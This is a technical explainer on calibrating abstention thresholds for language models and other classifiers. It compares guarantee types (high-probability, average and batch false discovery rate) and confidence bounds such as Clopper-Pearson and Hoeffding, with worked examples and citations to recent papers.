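# Calibrating when a model should abstain: conservative confidence bounds, lost correct answers and tighter alternatives

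## Abstention rules, calibration data and excess abstention

In selective prediction, a machine-learning model answers some questions and declines the rest. A medical question-answering system, for example, might return a diagnosis when its confidence is high and "I don't know" otherwise. People who deploy such a system usually want to limit errors, for instance by requiring that at most 5% of the answers that reach users be wrong. A system that declines every question meets any such limit, so the difficulty is in meeting it while still delivering most of the model's correct answers. The standard statistical methods discard many correct answers to be sure of meeting the limit.

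*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of abstention to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for deciding when a classifier should reject an input, given penalties for both errors and rejections. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener gave the subject its modern form in 2010, as a trade-off between how many inputs a classifier accepts and how often it errs on those it accepts.

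### The model, the score and the threshold

The model stays fixed and produces one answer to each question. Each answer gets an uncertainty score U, which is lower when the model is more confident. U can be computed in many ways. For multiple-choice questions, *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options, scaled so that 0 means all the probability is on one option and 1 means it is spread evenly. For open trivia questions, the paper uses the average negative log-probability of the tokens (word pieces) in the answer.

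The system accepts an answer if U is at or below a threshold λ, and abstains otherwise. Write E = 1 if the answer is wrong and E = 0 if it is right. Three quantities then describe any threshold:

- Retention is the share of all questions that the system answers, P(U ≤ λ).
- Selective risk is the error rate among accepted answers, P(E = 1 | U ≤ λ). It has no value if the system accepts nothing.
- Power is the share of all correct answers that the system accepts, P(U ≤ λ | E = 0).

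Many papers call retention "coverage". Conformal prediction, the family of methods behind much of this work, uses the same word for the chance that a set of candidate answers contains the true one.

Whether an answer is wrong depends on the grading rule. Wang, Ye and colleagues compared trivia answers with a list of accepted aliases, whereas Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, by default counted an answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference was at least 0.6. A limit on selective risk applies only to errors as the rule defines them, so an inaccurate rule weakens the limit.

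### Ten questions

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. We sort the answers from lowest to highest uncertainty score, then loosen the threshold to accept one more answer at a time.

| Answers accepted | Newest answer | Errors so far | Retention | Selective risk | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 10% | 0% | 1/7 |
| 2 | right | 0 | 20% | 0% | 2/7 |
| 3 | wrong | 1 | 30% | 33.3% | 2/7 |
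| 4 | right | 1 | 40% | 25% | 3/7 |
| 5 | right | 1 | 50% | 20% | 4/7 |
| 6 | right | 1 | 60% | 16.7% | 5/7 |
| 7 | wrong | 2 | 70% | 28.6% | 5/7 |
| 8 | right | 2 | 80% | 25% | 6/7 |
| 9 | right | 2 | 90% | 22.2% | 7/7 |
| 10 | wrong | 3 | 100% | 30% | 7/7 |

The risk-retention curve plots selective risk against retention. In this example, selective risk is zero for the first two answers, rises to 33% at the third, falls to 17% by the sixth, rises again, and ends at 30%, the model's error rate when it answers everything. Loosening the threshold never reduces retention or power. It can raise selective risk, but it can also lower it, because accepting another correct answer reduces the proportion of errors among the accepted answers.

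With a target error rate α of 20%, the thresholds that accept one, two, five or six answers meet the target, but those that accept three or four do not. Someone who starts at the strictest threshold and stops at the first failure keeps two answers, whereas checking every threshold would let them keep six.

Some of this zigzag comes from having only ten questions. With millions, the curve would be much smoother, but it might still dip. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the exact condition for avoiding dips. In terms of risk, loosening the threshold never lowers selective risk if and only if every band of newly admitted answers is at least as error-prone as the answers already accepted. This is because selective risk after loosening is a weighted average of the old selective risk and the new band's error rate, so it falls exactly when the new band has a lower error rate than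 the answers already accepted. Real scores do break this condition. On film-rating data split by time, Doku found that a confidence signal based on the number of past ratings violated the expected ordering three times, as often as abstaining at random. Signals that accounted for recency or disagreement between models still violated it once or twice.

### Why a threshold that passes on calibration data can fail

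The true curve is unknown, so it has to be estimated from a calibration set of labelled questions that were not used to train the model. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, suggest around 500 questions as a moderate number. The obvious procedure is to plot the curve for those questions and choose the loosest threshold that meets the target, but this can go wrong in two ways.

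Sampling error is one reason a threshold can pass calibration but miss its target. If a threshold has a true selective risk of 30% against a target of 20%, and it accepts ten calibration answers, there is a 38% chance that two or fewer are wrong and the threshold seems to pass. If it accepts a hundred, the chance of 20 or fewer errors is under 2%. These figures come from the binomial distribution, assuming independent questions and a threshold fixed in advance. Sampling error depends on the number of accepted answers, so a strict threshold can leave very little evidence even in a large calibration set. The error shrinks roughly with the square root of that number, so halving it takes about four times as many accepted answers.

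Selecting among several thresholds also makes a false pass more likely. If twenty candidate thresholds all have a true selective risk of 30%, and each is tested on its own hundred accepted answers, any one of them passes with probability under 2%, but the chance that at least one passes is about 28%. Real candidates share data, since a looser threshold accepts everything that a stricter one does, and this reduces the inflation without removing it. The measured risk at the loosest passing threshold also tends to be too low. Unless that threshold accepts every answer, it stops immediately before a calibration error that would have pushed the measured risk above the target, as the six-answer threshold does in the table. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) sets a closely related problem as an exercise. Two pretrained models each have a valid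 guarantee, but if the one with the lower error on the calibration set is chosen, its guarantee may no longer hold.

### Exchangeability and "distribution-free"

Calibration data can only inform decisions about future questions if the calibration questions resemble the future ones. The weakest assumption in common use is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration questions and the new question is equally likely. If that holds and no two scores tie, the new question's score is equally likely to take any rank among all the scores. Much of the theory relies on this fact. Questions drawn at random without replacement from a fixed pool are exchangeable. So are questions drawn independently from the same distribution, which is a stronger assumption.

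Exchangeable data need not be independent. If someone tosses a fair coin once and writes the result down a thousand times, the list is exchangeable because shuffling it changes nothing, yet it holds no more information than a single toss. Counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, its average is always 0 or 1, whereas the average of a thousand independent tosses would usually be close to the true value of one half. Guarantees that hold with a stated probability over the draw of the calibration set rely on averages being close to their true values, so they generally assume independent sampling. Guarantees that hold only on average often need only exchangeability.

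Methods of this kind are called "distribution-free". Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates use the term to mean that the result needs no parametric model of the data and no smoothness conditions. In conformal prediction, the result also holds even if the predictive model is poor, and at finite sample sizes, not only in the limit.

The guarantee no longer holds if the questions change after calibration, because the change violates the assumption behind it. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) calibrated a single threshold for all questions and then shifted the mix of question groups. The error rate exceeded the budget in up to 47% of trials.

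A guarantee does not mean that the system will be useful. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that prediction sets keep their guarantee even when the scores are random noise, but the sets become worthless. The same is true of abstention. If the score is noise, the selective risk at every threshold equals the model's overall error rate. A model that is wrong 30% of the time then cannot meet a 20% target at any threshold, and the only safe course is to decline everything.

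### The ideal threshold and excess abstention

The baseline for measuring how much a cautious method loses is the ideal threshold, which has the highest retention among all thresholds with selective risk at most α. Choosing it would require knowing the true error rates. Excess abstention is the ideal threshold's retention minus the calibrated threshold's retention. Risk slack is α minus the calibrated threshold's actual selective risk.

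If each of the ten questions represents a tenth of all future questions, the table gives true rates. At a 20% target, the ideal threshold accepts six answers, for a retention of 60%. A cautious method that stops at two has a retention of 20%, an excess abstention of 40 percentage points and a slack of 20 points. Of the four extra answers it declines, three were right and one was wrong, so excess abstention is not quite a count of lost correct answers; power tracks those. By definition, any threshold that retains more than the ideal one breaks the target, but one that retains less can break it too, as the three-answer threshold does.

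Slack is easier to estimate than excess abstention, but results from Wang, Ye and colleagues show that it is a risky measure of waste. With a 20% target error rate on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, the language model Qwen2.5-32B was wrong about 16% of the time when it answered practically everything, so the ideal threshold would exclude almost no questions. The most cautious rule they tested kept 67% of the questions at an error rate of 5.4%, which gives a slack of about 15 points and an excess abstention of roughly 33 points. On ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions, a looser rule with the same model and target kept 99.9% of the questions at an error rate of 4.7%. The slack was again about 15 points, but there was almost no excess abstention, because the model was much more accurate than the target required.

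### What setting a threshold leaves alone

The ideal threshold is the best one only for a given score. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use a more demanding benchmark, an oracle that accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. With the ten questions in that order, a 20% target would allow eight answers (seven right, one wrong). The cautious method keeps two, six fewer than the oracle. Two of those six are lost because the score ranked errors ahead of correct answers, and no threshold could recover them. The other four are excess abstentions that a better method of setting the threshold could avoid.

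Improving the score is therefore a separate task. Probability calibration is also separate, despite sharing a name with the calibration set. It aims to make stated confidence match accuracy, so that, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Rescaling confidence without reordering the answers changes the threshold's numerical scale but doesn't change the risk-retention curve. The most common technique, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This can reorder answers, but only slightly. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments on the image benchmark CIFAR-100, it brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy but left the distance to the oracle largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder the answers, reduced that distance the most. Some calibration techniques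 can do harm. Histogram binning, for example, gives many different answers the same score, which loses their order within each bin.

Developers can also train a model to abstain. R-Tuning fine-tunes a language model on examples built to teach it when to refuse, and SelectiveNet trains a network's predictions and rejections together. Either method may produce a much better system, but the new model has a different risk-retention curve, so a threshold set for the old model carries no guarantee for the new one. The operator has to calibrate again, on questions that the new training did not use.

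## Choosing what the guarantee promises

A hospital that wants at most 10% of accepted answers to be wrong has to decide what the 10% applies to. The threshold depends on which questions are in the calibration set, and a different set would have given a different threshold and true error rate. The limit can apply to the error rate at the threshold the hospital uses, to the average error rate over all the thresholds it might have gotten, or to the share of errors in a batch of answers. Methods exist for each version, and a rule that satisfies one can fail another badly.

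### Three versions of the same limit

Write λ̂ for the threshold fitted from the calibration set, and r(λ) and R(λ) for the true retention and true selective risk at a threshold λ. The high-probability guarantee concerns the fitted threshold itself:

P( R(λ̂) ≤ α, or the system declines everything ) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is over draws of the calibration set. With α = 10% and δ = 5%, at least 95% of possible calibration sets lead either to a threshold with a true error rate of at most 10% or to no threshold at all, in which case the model declines everything. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) defines this guarantee for error measures in general, and *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) applies it to question answering. The theorem in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) explicitly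 counts a calibration run that returns no threshold as a success.

The average guarantee treats the calibration set and the new question as one joint random draw. Let A = 1 if the system accepts the new answer and 0 if it abstains, with E = 1 for a wrong answer as before. The guarantee is

mean(A × E) / mean(A) ≤ α

where both means run over calibration sets as well as new questions. The left-hand side, the average selective risk, is the expected number of accepted errors divided by the expected number of acceptances. It also equals mean[ r(λ̂) R(λ̂) ] / mean[ r(λ̂) ], so a calibration set that leads to a loose threshold counts for more than one that leads to a strict threshold. Wang, Aniri and colleagues aim for this guarantee, as do Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, who use it to decide when a language model's verdict on two competing responses is reliable enough to keep. Angelopoulos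 (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, also averages over the calibration data and the new question together.

The false discovery rate of a batch comes from multiple testing, the part of statistics that deals with running many tests at once. Suppose a batch of m questions arrives, and the system accepts N answers, of which V are wrong. The guarantee is

mean( V / max(1, N) ) ≤ α

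Taking the larger of 1 and N avoids division by zero and means an empty batch counts as error-free. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) uses this measure for shortlisting job applicants and candidate drugs, where each name on the shortlist costs about the same to follow up. Its method, conformal selection, sets a new cut-off for each batch.

The average guarantee limits a ratio of means, and the batch guarantee limits a mean of ratios. For example, a rule might return one of two thresholds, each on half of calibration draws. The loose threshold accepts 80% of questions, with 12% of the accepted answers wrong, and the strict one accepts 20%, with 4% wrong. The average selective risk is (0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 4%) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 10.4%. For a large batch, the false discovery rate is about 8%, because both thresholds count equally however many questions they accept.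 With a 10% target, this rule meets the batch limit, narrowly misses the average limit, and breaks the high-probability limit on half of all draws. If the error rates were 4% at the loose threshold and 18% at the strict one, the average selective risk would be 6.8% and the batch rate about 11%, so the rule would meet the average limit but not the batch limit.

In small batches, the false discovery rate can also be well below the selective risk. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) writes the false discovery rate as the chance of accepting anything, multiplied by the expected share of errors when something is accepted. Suppose a fixed threshold has 10% retention and 15% selective risk. In a batch of five independent questions, the chance of accepting at least one answer is 41%, so the false discovery rate is 0.41 × 15%, or about 6%. The rule meets a 10% target even though 15% of the answers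 it releases are wrong. In a batch of a hundred, the rate is almost 15%. *Large-scale Multiple Testing* (2023) gives the general result that the two measures agree in the limit of many tests if each test uses the same fixed cut-off. Without those conditions the gap can be large, and *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) reports a simulation in which controlling the ratio of means did not control the mean of ratios at a similar level.

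### What "FDR" means in a given paper

Researchers use "false discovery rate", or FDR, for all three quantities, and for some others. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026), a paper on conformal selection, uses the batch definition. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) counts settings of a system, such as candidate thresholds, rather than answers.

| Work | What "FDR" refers to |
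|---|---|
| Wang, Duan and colleagues | True selective risk at the fitted threshold, limited with probability 1 − δ |
| Dong and Shinnou | True selective risk at a threshold, called "marginal" FDR, limited with probability 1 − δ |
| Badshah and colleagues | Expected accepted errors divided by expected acceptances, averaged over calibration sets |
| Wang, Aniri and colleagues | A label on plots for the observed share of errors among accepted test answers |
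| Jin and Candès; *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* | Mean share of errors among the items selected from a batch |
| *Learn then Test* | Mean share of false labels among those predicted for a single image |
| *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* | Mean share of unreliable settings among those certified |

Papers use "marginal" in different senses. Dong and Shinnou use it for an error rate at one threshold, which they then limit with high probability, while Badshah and colleagues use it for an average over calibration sets. An auditor therefore has to check what the probability or expectation in the theorem is taken over.

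### How far fitted thresholds stray from the target

Suppose a rule loosens the threshold until the error rate on the calibration set reaches a 10% target, with about 1,000 answers accepted and 100 of them wrong. Dong and Shinnou show that, at a threshold λ fixed in advance, the number of errors among n accepted answers follows a binomial distribution whose error probability is the true risk, R(λ). With n = 1,000 and a true risk of 10%, the measured error rate has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points.

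That sampling error carries over into the fitted threshold. Suppose that, at the threshold where the true risk is exactly 10%, only 91 of the 1,000 accepted calibration answers are wrong. The measured rate is then 9.1%, so the rule keeps loosening the threshold until the measured rate reaches 10%, where the true risk is close to 11%. If 109 are wrong instead, the rule stops earlier, at a true risk of about 9%. Across calibration draws, the true risk of the fitted threshold is therefore centred near 10%, with a spread of about one percentage point, and it exceeds the target roughly half the time. Under a normal approximation, it exceeds 11% on about one draw in seven and 12% on about one in sixty. The approximation assumes that risk rises steadily around the target and that the gap between the measured and true risk curves stays roughly constant there.

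The rules of Wang, Aniri and colleagues and of Badshah and colleagues include a small safety correction, which allows 99 errors instead of 100 at 1,000 accepted answers. This lowers the centre of the error-rate distribution by a tenth of a percentage point, but the error rate at the fitted threshold still exceeds the target on about 46% of calibration draws. More data narrows the spread of error rates, from 3 points with 100 accepted answers to about half a point with 4,000, but the proportion of draws that exceed the target stays near one half.

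Published averages can hide how often individual thresholds miss the target. Badshah and colleagues report error rates of 9.7% to 9.9% at a 10% target, averaged over 1,000 random splits of the data. Each split had 1,000 calibration examples, so the rule accepted at most 1,000, and the spread is at least 0.95 points by the same arithmetic. With an average of 9.8%, about four thresholds in ten or more would exceed 10% in use. The average guarantee allows this, but "consistently satisfies the target" would not be true of every deployment.

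A rule with a high-probability guarantee at δ = 5% has to allow for sampling variation in the error rate. With 1,000 accepted answers, it has to aim for an error rate of roughly 8.4%, about 1.6 points below the 10% target, which it achieves by abstaining more often.

### One hospital or a weekly recalibration

A hospital that calibrates once gets one draw from this distribution and keeps it. If its threshold has a true risk of 11%, the hospital should expect 5,500 errors in 50,000 accepted answers instead of 5,000. Answering more questions only brings the observed rate closer to 11%. Other calibration sets would have given thresholds with a 9% risk, but that doesn't reduce this hospital's errors. The average guarantee alone therefore offers it little reassurance. The high-probability guarantee is more relevant because it limits the chance that the hospital's own threshold exceeds the target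 risk.

A platform that recalibrates every week on fresh labelled questions draws 52 thresholds a year, and the spread of their average is 0.95 / √52, or about 0.13 points. If weekly traffic is steady, the platform's total errors for the year divided by its total accepted answers is also close to what the average guarantee limits, since weeks with looser thresholds contribute more answers to both totals. The high-probability guarantee doesn't make every week safe. If each week has an independent 5% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in the year is 93%.

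The platform's advantage depends on new labels. If it recalibrates weekly but mostly reuses the same labelled questions, a lucky draw in January still affects the threshold in March, and the year's average includes far fewer than 52 independent draws. Users who only visit in a bad week don't benefit from the good weeks.

These two perspectives can conflict within one contract. A vendor might calibrate the same system separately for 200 hospitals, each time with about 1,000 accepted answers and a rule that aims exactly at a 10% error rate. The vendor can truthfully report an overall error rate of about 10%, but about 100 of the hospitals have thresholds with error rates above that limit, and about 29 have error rates above 11%. If the vendor switched to a high-probability guarantee with a 5% failure probability for each hospital, ten hospitals could still be above the limit. Wang, Ye and colleagues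 likewise allow a 5% failure probability for each certificate, not for the whole collection, so an average of three failures across the 60 combinations in their main experiments would be consistent with their guarantee.

The guarantee therefore allows some failures. In an experiment on recognising unfamiliar images, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues set δ to 10%, and one of their procedures exceeded its limits 10% of the time. They present this as a strength because a procedure that failed less often would have been more cautious than the user asked for.

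### Is the high-probability guarantee stronger?

A rule can satisfy the high-probability guarantee without satisfying the average guarantee, and the linear loss shows why. This can happen even though the high-probability guarantee looks stricter, since the average guarantee can hold when half of the draws exceed the target.

The linear loss is 1 − α for an accepted error, −α for an accepted correct answer and 0 for an abstention. At a threshold λ, its mean over new questions is r(λ) × (R(λ) − α). Averaging over calibration sets too and dividing by the mean retention gives an identity:

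average selective risk = α + (mean linear loss) / (mean retention)

Now suppose the high-probability guarantee holds. On the calibration sets where the threshold meets the target or the system declines everything, the mean linear loss is at most zero. The remaining calibration sets have a total probability of at most δ, and on those the loss can't exceed 1 − α, its value when the system accepts every question and gets every one wrong. The overall mean linear loss is then at most (1 − α)δ, so

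average selective risk ≤ α + (1 − α)δ / (mean retention)

Wang, Ye and colleagues derive this bound for their own method, but the same steps work for any rule with a high-probability guarantee. With α = 10% and δ = 5%, the bound is 15% at a mean retention of 90%, 17.5% at 60%, and an uninformative 100% at 5%. The bound rises as retention falls because a rule that accepts few answers overall has few correct ones to dilute the errors it accepts when the guarantee fails.

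In ordinary use the bound is far too pessimistic. Thresholds that fail usually exceed the target by about one percentage point rather than 90, and those from the other draws fall below it with some margin. In the example above, the rule with an 8.4% target has an average selective risk near 8.4%, even though one threshold in twenty exceeds 10%. An operator who needs proof of both guarantees can use stricter settings. If mean retention is at least 60%, a high-probability guarantee with a target of 8.4% and δ = 1% also limits the average selective risk to 10%.

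The guarantees differ when a threshold rarely passes calibration. Wang, Ye and colleagues construct a case where the model is wrong 40% of the time, the target is 20% and the uncertainty score carries no information. The only candidate threshold accepts everything, so its selective risk is 40%. The procedure tests this threshold on 20 labelled questions with δ = 5%. If all 20 answers are correct, the upper confidence bound on the error rate is 13.9% and the threshold passes. If any answer is wrong, the threshold fails and the system declines every question.

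The chance of 20 correct answers in a row is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. The procedure therefore releases a bad threshold far less often than the permitted 5% and easily satisfies the high-probability guarantee. But when it does accept answers, 40% of them are wrong, because the decision to accept depended on earlier questions, which have no bearing on whether the new answer is right. Runs that end in full abstention add nothing to the expected errors or the expected acceptances, so the average selective risk is exactly 40%, twice the target. The false discovery rate of a batch is below 0.002% because those runs count as error-free.

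A procedure that almost never answers does little damage, but someone who has a passing threshold still needs to know how far to trust it. The high-probability guarantee covers all calibration draws, including those that return no threshold, and does not state a confidence level for only the draws that pass. Suppose a team tests 100 combinations of model and score, each with its own calibration data. Ninety have no threshold that meets the target, and each passes with probability 5%. The other ten are good, and each passes with probability 80%. On average, 4.5 bad combinations and 8 good ones pass, so 36% of the certified thresholds break the target, even though every test kept to its 5% limit. An auditor should therefore ask how many calibration attempts ended in full abstention before the one that passed.

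The high-probability guarantee also generally requires calibration questions to be independent, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. Dong and Shinnou state their guarantee under exchangeability, but their proof uses the binomial distribution, which requires independence. If many calibration questions come from the same few patients, the effective sample size is smaller than the number of questions, and the true failure probability can be well above δ.

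Some papers offer both average and high-probability guarantees, or combine them. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) presents one variant with an average guarantee, which has to recompute its thresholds for every new question, and another with a high-probability guarantee, which takes less computation because it reuses them. Wang, Ye and colleagues divide their labelled data into parts with different roles, including one that certifies a safe starting threshold and another that sets the final threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ over the certifying part, their method limits selective risk on average over the part that sets the final threshold. Even when certification succeeds, selective risk at the final threshold can still exceed the target on some draws of that last part, though a user could easily read "95% confidence" as a statement about the final threshold.

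### Individual questions and subgroups

Neither guarantee limits the chance of error on a particular question. Accepted answers range from very safe ones to ones that barely passed, and the limit covers only their overall error rate. In one experiment, Wang, Ye and colleagues loosened a cautious threshold for Qwen2.5-32B on CommonsenseQA, with a target error rate of 20%. The extra answers this admitted were wrong 23.4% of the time, which is above the target, even though the error rate among all accepted answers was 7.8%.

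The overall error rate can also meet the target while one group of questions has a much higher error rate. Suppose 90% of a hospital's accepted answers concern common conditions and 5% of those are wrong, while the other 10% concern rare conditions and 55% of those are wrong. The overall error rate is 10%, which meets the target, yet most accepted answers about rare conditions are wrong. Lowering δ gives the hospital more certainty about the overall rate but doesn't limit the error rate for rare conditions. Limiting the rate in each group requires a calibration method that takes the groups into account.

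Selection by the system itself can create such a group. Jin and Candès built prediction sets for molecules that might act against HIV, only 3% of which were active. The sets contained the true outcome for 90% of all molecules. But among the molecules whose set contained only the label "active", about 80% were inactive, and more than 35% were still inactive when the sets were right 99% of the time overall. Wang, Aniri and colleagues found a related problem when a second model receives only the questions that the first declines. Calibrating each model separately to the same target did not keep the combined system within that target, so they calibrated both thresholds together.

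## Setting a threshold with an upper confidence bound

The high-probability guarantee is about a threshold's true error rate, but an operator can observe only the number of errors on the calibration set. An upper confidence bound, calculated from that count, is a value that the true error rate exceeds with probability at most δ. The threshold passes if the bound is at or below α. The choice of bound matters because the gap between the observed error rate and the bound causes much of the excess abstention in these methods.

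### Testing one threshold

Suppose the operator fixes a threshold λ before looking at any calibration labels. The test then has four steps:

1. Count the calibration answers with an uncertainty score at or below λ. Call this number N.
2. Count how many of those N answers are wrong. Call this number K.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound B from N, K and δ. If N is zero, set B to 1.
4. Accept the threshold if B ≤ α, and reject it otherwise.

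If the true selective risk R(λ) is above α, the threshold can pass only when B falls below R(λ), which happens with probability at most δ. This guarantee covers a single threshold, so an operator who tries many must either correct for multiple testing or fix the testing order in advance.

### Why the error count is binomial

Both N and K vary from one calibration set to another, which might seem to complicate step 3. Dong and Shinnou deal with this by sorting every calibration question into one of three categories. With retention r and selective risk R at the fixed threshold, the model

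- declines the question with probability 1 − r,
- accepts a correct answer with probability r(1 − R), or
- accepts a wrong answer with probability rR.

If the questions are independent draws from one distribution, the three counts follow a multinomial distribution. Now condition on the number of accepted answers being N. Each accepted answer is wrong with probability rR / (rR + r(1 − R)), and r cancels to leave R. So

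P(K = k | N) = C(N, k) Rᵏ (1 − R)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of N. This is the binomial distribution, the same as for K heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability R. The operator can therefore treat N as if it had been fixed from the start. A bound that fails with probability at most δ for every possible N also fails with probability at most δ overall.

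The derivation holds only if the operator chooses the threshold without using the labels and runs the model during calibration with the same settings as in deployment. If the sampling temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is, differs between the two, the R in the formula is the error rate of a different system from the one deployed.

### Hoeffding's bound

The simplest bound comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For N independent values between 0 and 1, the chance that their average falls short of the true mean by x or more is at most exp(−2Nx²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for x gives

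B = K/N + √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) )

The bound is the observed error rate plus a margin that depends only on N and δ. With N = 1,000 accepted answers, a target of 10% and δ = 5%, the margin is √(2.996 / 2,000), or 3.87 percentage points, so the observed error rate can be at most 6.13%. The threshold therefore passes with at most 61 errors, while a 10% error rate would be 100 errors.

### The Clopper-Pearson bound

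Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson worked directly with the binomial distribution in 1934. Their upper bound is the largest error rate at which seeing K or fewer errors would still have probability at least δ. For K < N, it is the value of B that solves

P( Binomial(N, B) ≤ K ) = δ

The upper bound is the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters K + 1 and N − K, which statistical software can compute. The bound is valid because it falls below the true error rate only when K is in the lower tail of its distribution, which happens with probability at most δ.

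The operator can test a threshold by assuming the true error rate is exactly α and calculating the probability of K or fewer errors, without computing B. The threshold passes if that probability is at most δ. For α = 10%, δ = 5% and 1,000 accepted answers, the probability of 84 or fewer errors is 4.9% and the probability of 85 or fewer is 6.1%. The Clopper-Pearson bound therefore permits 84 errors, 23 more than Hoeffding's.

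No valid rule of this kind can pass a threshold with 85 errors. A rule that did so would pass a threshold with a true risk just above 10% about 6.1% of the time, and the user asked for at most 5%. Hoeffding's bound is also valid, but it is much more conservative than the user requested. It passes a threshold only if there are 61 or fewer errors, which happens on about 1 in 130,000 calibration sets when the true risk is 10%.

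That extra safety reduces retention. With 1,000 accepted answers, a threshold with a true risk of 8%, which meets the 10% target, passes the Clopper-Pearson test on about 70% of calibration sets and the Hoeffding test on about 1%. At a true risk of 6%, the Hoeffding test rejects the threshold on about 40% of calibration sets, while the Clopper-Pearson test almost never rejects it.

### More data and rarer errors

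Both bounds approach the observed error rate as the number of accepted answers grows. The table gives the most errors a threshold can have and still pass at a 10% target and δ = 5%.

| Accepted answers | Errors at exactly 10% | Clopper-Pearson permits | Hoeffding permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4 | fails even with none |
| 500 | 50 | 38 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 84 | 61 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 368 | 322 |
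| 10,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 877 |

With 500 accepted answers, Clopper-Pearson permits an observed error rate of 7.6% and Hoeffding permits 4.4%. With 10,000, they permit 9.5% and about 8.8%. Both margins shrink, but Hoeffding's stays about two and a half times as wide. Clopper-Pearson permits an observed error rate of 8.4% with 1,000 accepted answers, while Hoeffding requires about 5,900 to permit the same rate.

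Wang, Duan and colleagues calibrated Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, with a target error rate of 15%. The average test error was 12.6% when they used half of the data for calibration and 10.2% when they used only a tenth. They present this as evidence that the method is robust with little data. The error rate does stay below the target, but the gap doubles from 2.4 to 4.8 percentage points.

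Hoeffding's bound is loosest when errors are rare, and people who use abstention usually want low error rates. A single right-or-wrong outcome has variance R(1 − R), which is 0.25 at an error rate of 50%, 0.09 at 10% and about 0.01 at 1%. The observed rate therefore varies much less when errors are rare, and the Clopper-Pearson bound accounts for this. Hoeffding's margin doesn't depend on the error rate, so it has to allow for the largest possible variance. At a 1% target with 1,000 accepted answers, the margin is 3.87 points, nearly four times the target. No threshold can pass, even with no errors, whereas Clopper-Pearson permits four errors.

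*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) suggests that 1,000 to 10,000 calibration points are enough to bring the bound within 10% of the true risk (at most 11% when the true risk is 10%). It estimates about 1,000 points for risks near 10% and a few thousand for risks near 1%, based on simulations that included smoothly varying losses as well as right-or-wrong ones. These numbers look too low for right-or-wrong errors. With δ = 10% and an observed error rate equal to the true one, the Clopper-Pearson bound meets the same criterion at about 1,700 accepted answers for a 10% error rate and about 19,000 for a 1% error rate. An abstaining system needs more calibration questions than this, because it doesn't answer all of them.

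### Partial errors and the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound

Some applications grade answers on a scale. If a long answer makes ten factual claims and two are false, its loss might be 0.2. The total loss over the accepted answers then no longer follows a binomial distribution, so the Clopper-Pearson bound doesn't apply.

Bates and colleagues combine two inequalities for this case. Write S for the total loss over N accepted answers, with the average S/N below α, and define

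h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln( (1 − a)/(1 − b) )

The threshold passes if the smaller of these two numbers is at most δ:

exp( −N × h(S/N, α) )  and  e × P( Binomial(N, α) ≤ S rounded up )

The first is a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality that accounts for how far α is from 50%. The second comes from Vidmantas Bentkus, who showed that all-or-nothing losses are the worst case up to a factor of e, about 2.72. In the example with 1,000 accepted answers, the total loss can be at most 77 under the sharper Hoeffding inequality and 80 under Bentkus's, so the limit under the combined rule is 80.

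That is only four fewer than the exact binomial calculation gives, and the factor of e accounts for the difference. The factor is unnecessary when every loss is 0 or 1, and Bates and colleagues say that the exact binomial bound should always be used in that case.

The Hoeffding-Bentkus bound is loose when losses vary little. Suppose each of the 1,000 accepted answers has a loss of 0.09. Nothing in the sample suggests that the average is unstable, but the losses total 90, so the threshold fails. For graded losses, Bates and colleagues recommend a bound that is based on a betting argument and tightens when the observed losses vary less.

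### The smallest sample that can pass

A threshold can fail even when every accepted calibration answer is correct. With no errors, the Clopper-Pearson equation reduces to (1 − B)ᴺ = δ, so the bound is 1 − δ^(1/N). It is at or below α only if

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

At α = δ = 5%, this gives 58.4, so the operator needs 59 accepted answers with no errors. If the true error rate were 5%, a run of 58 correct answers would have probability 5.1%, and a run of 59 would have probability 4.85%. One error raises the requirement to 93 accepted answers, and two errors raise it to 124.

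The requirement grows quickly as the target falls. For δ = 5%, the minimum numbers of accepted answers with no errors are:

| Target error rate | Clopper-Pearson | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 38 |
| 10% | 29 | 150 |
| 5% | 59 | 600 |
| 2% | 149 | 3,745 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,979 |

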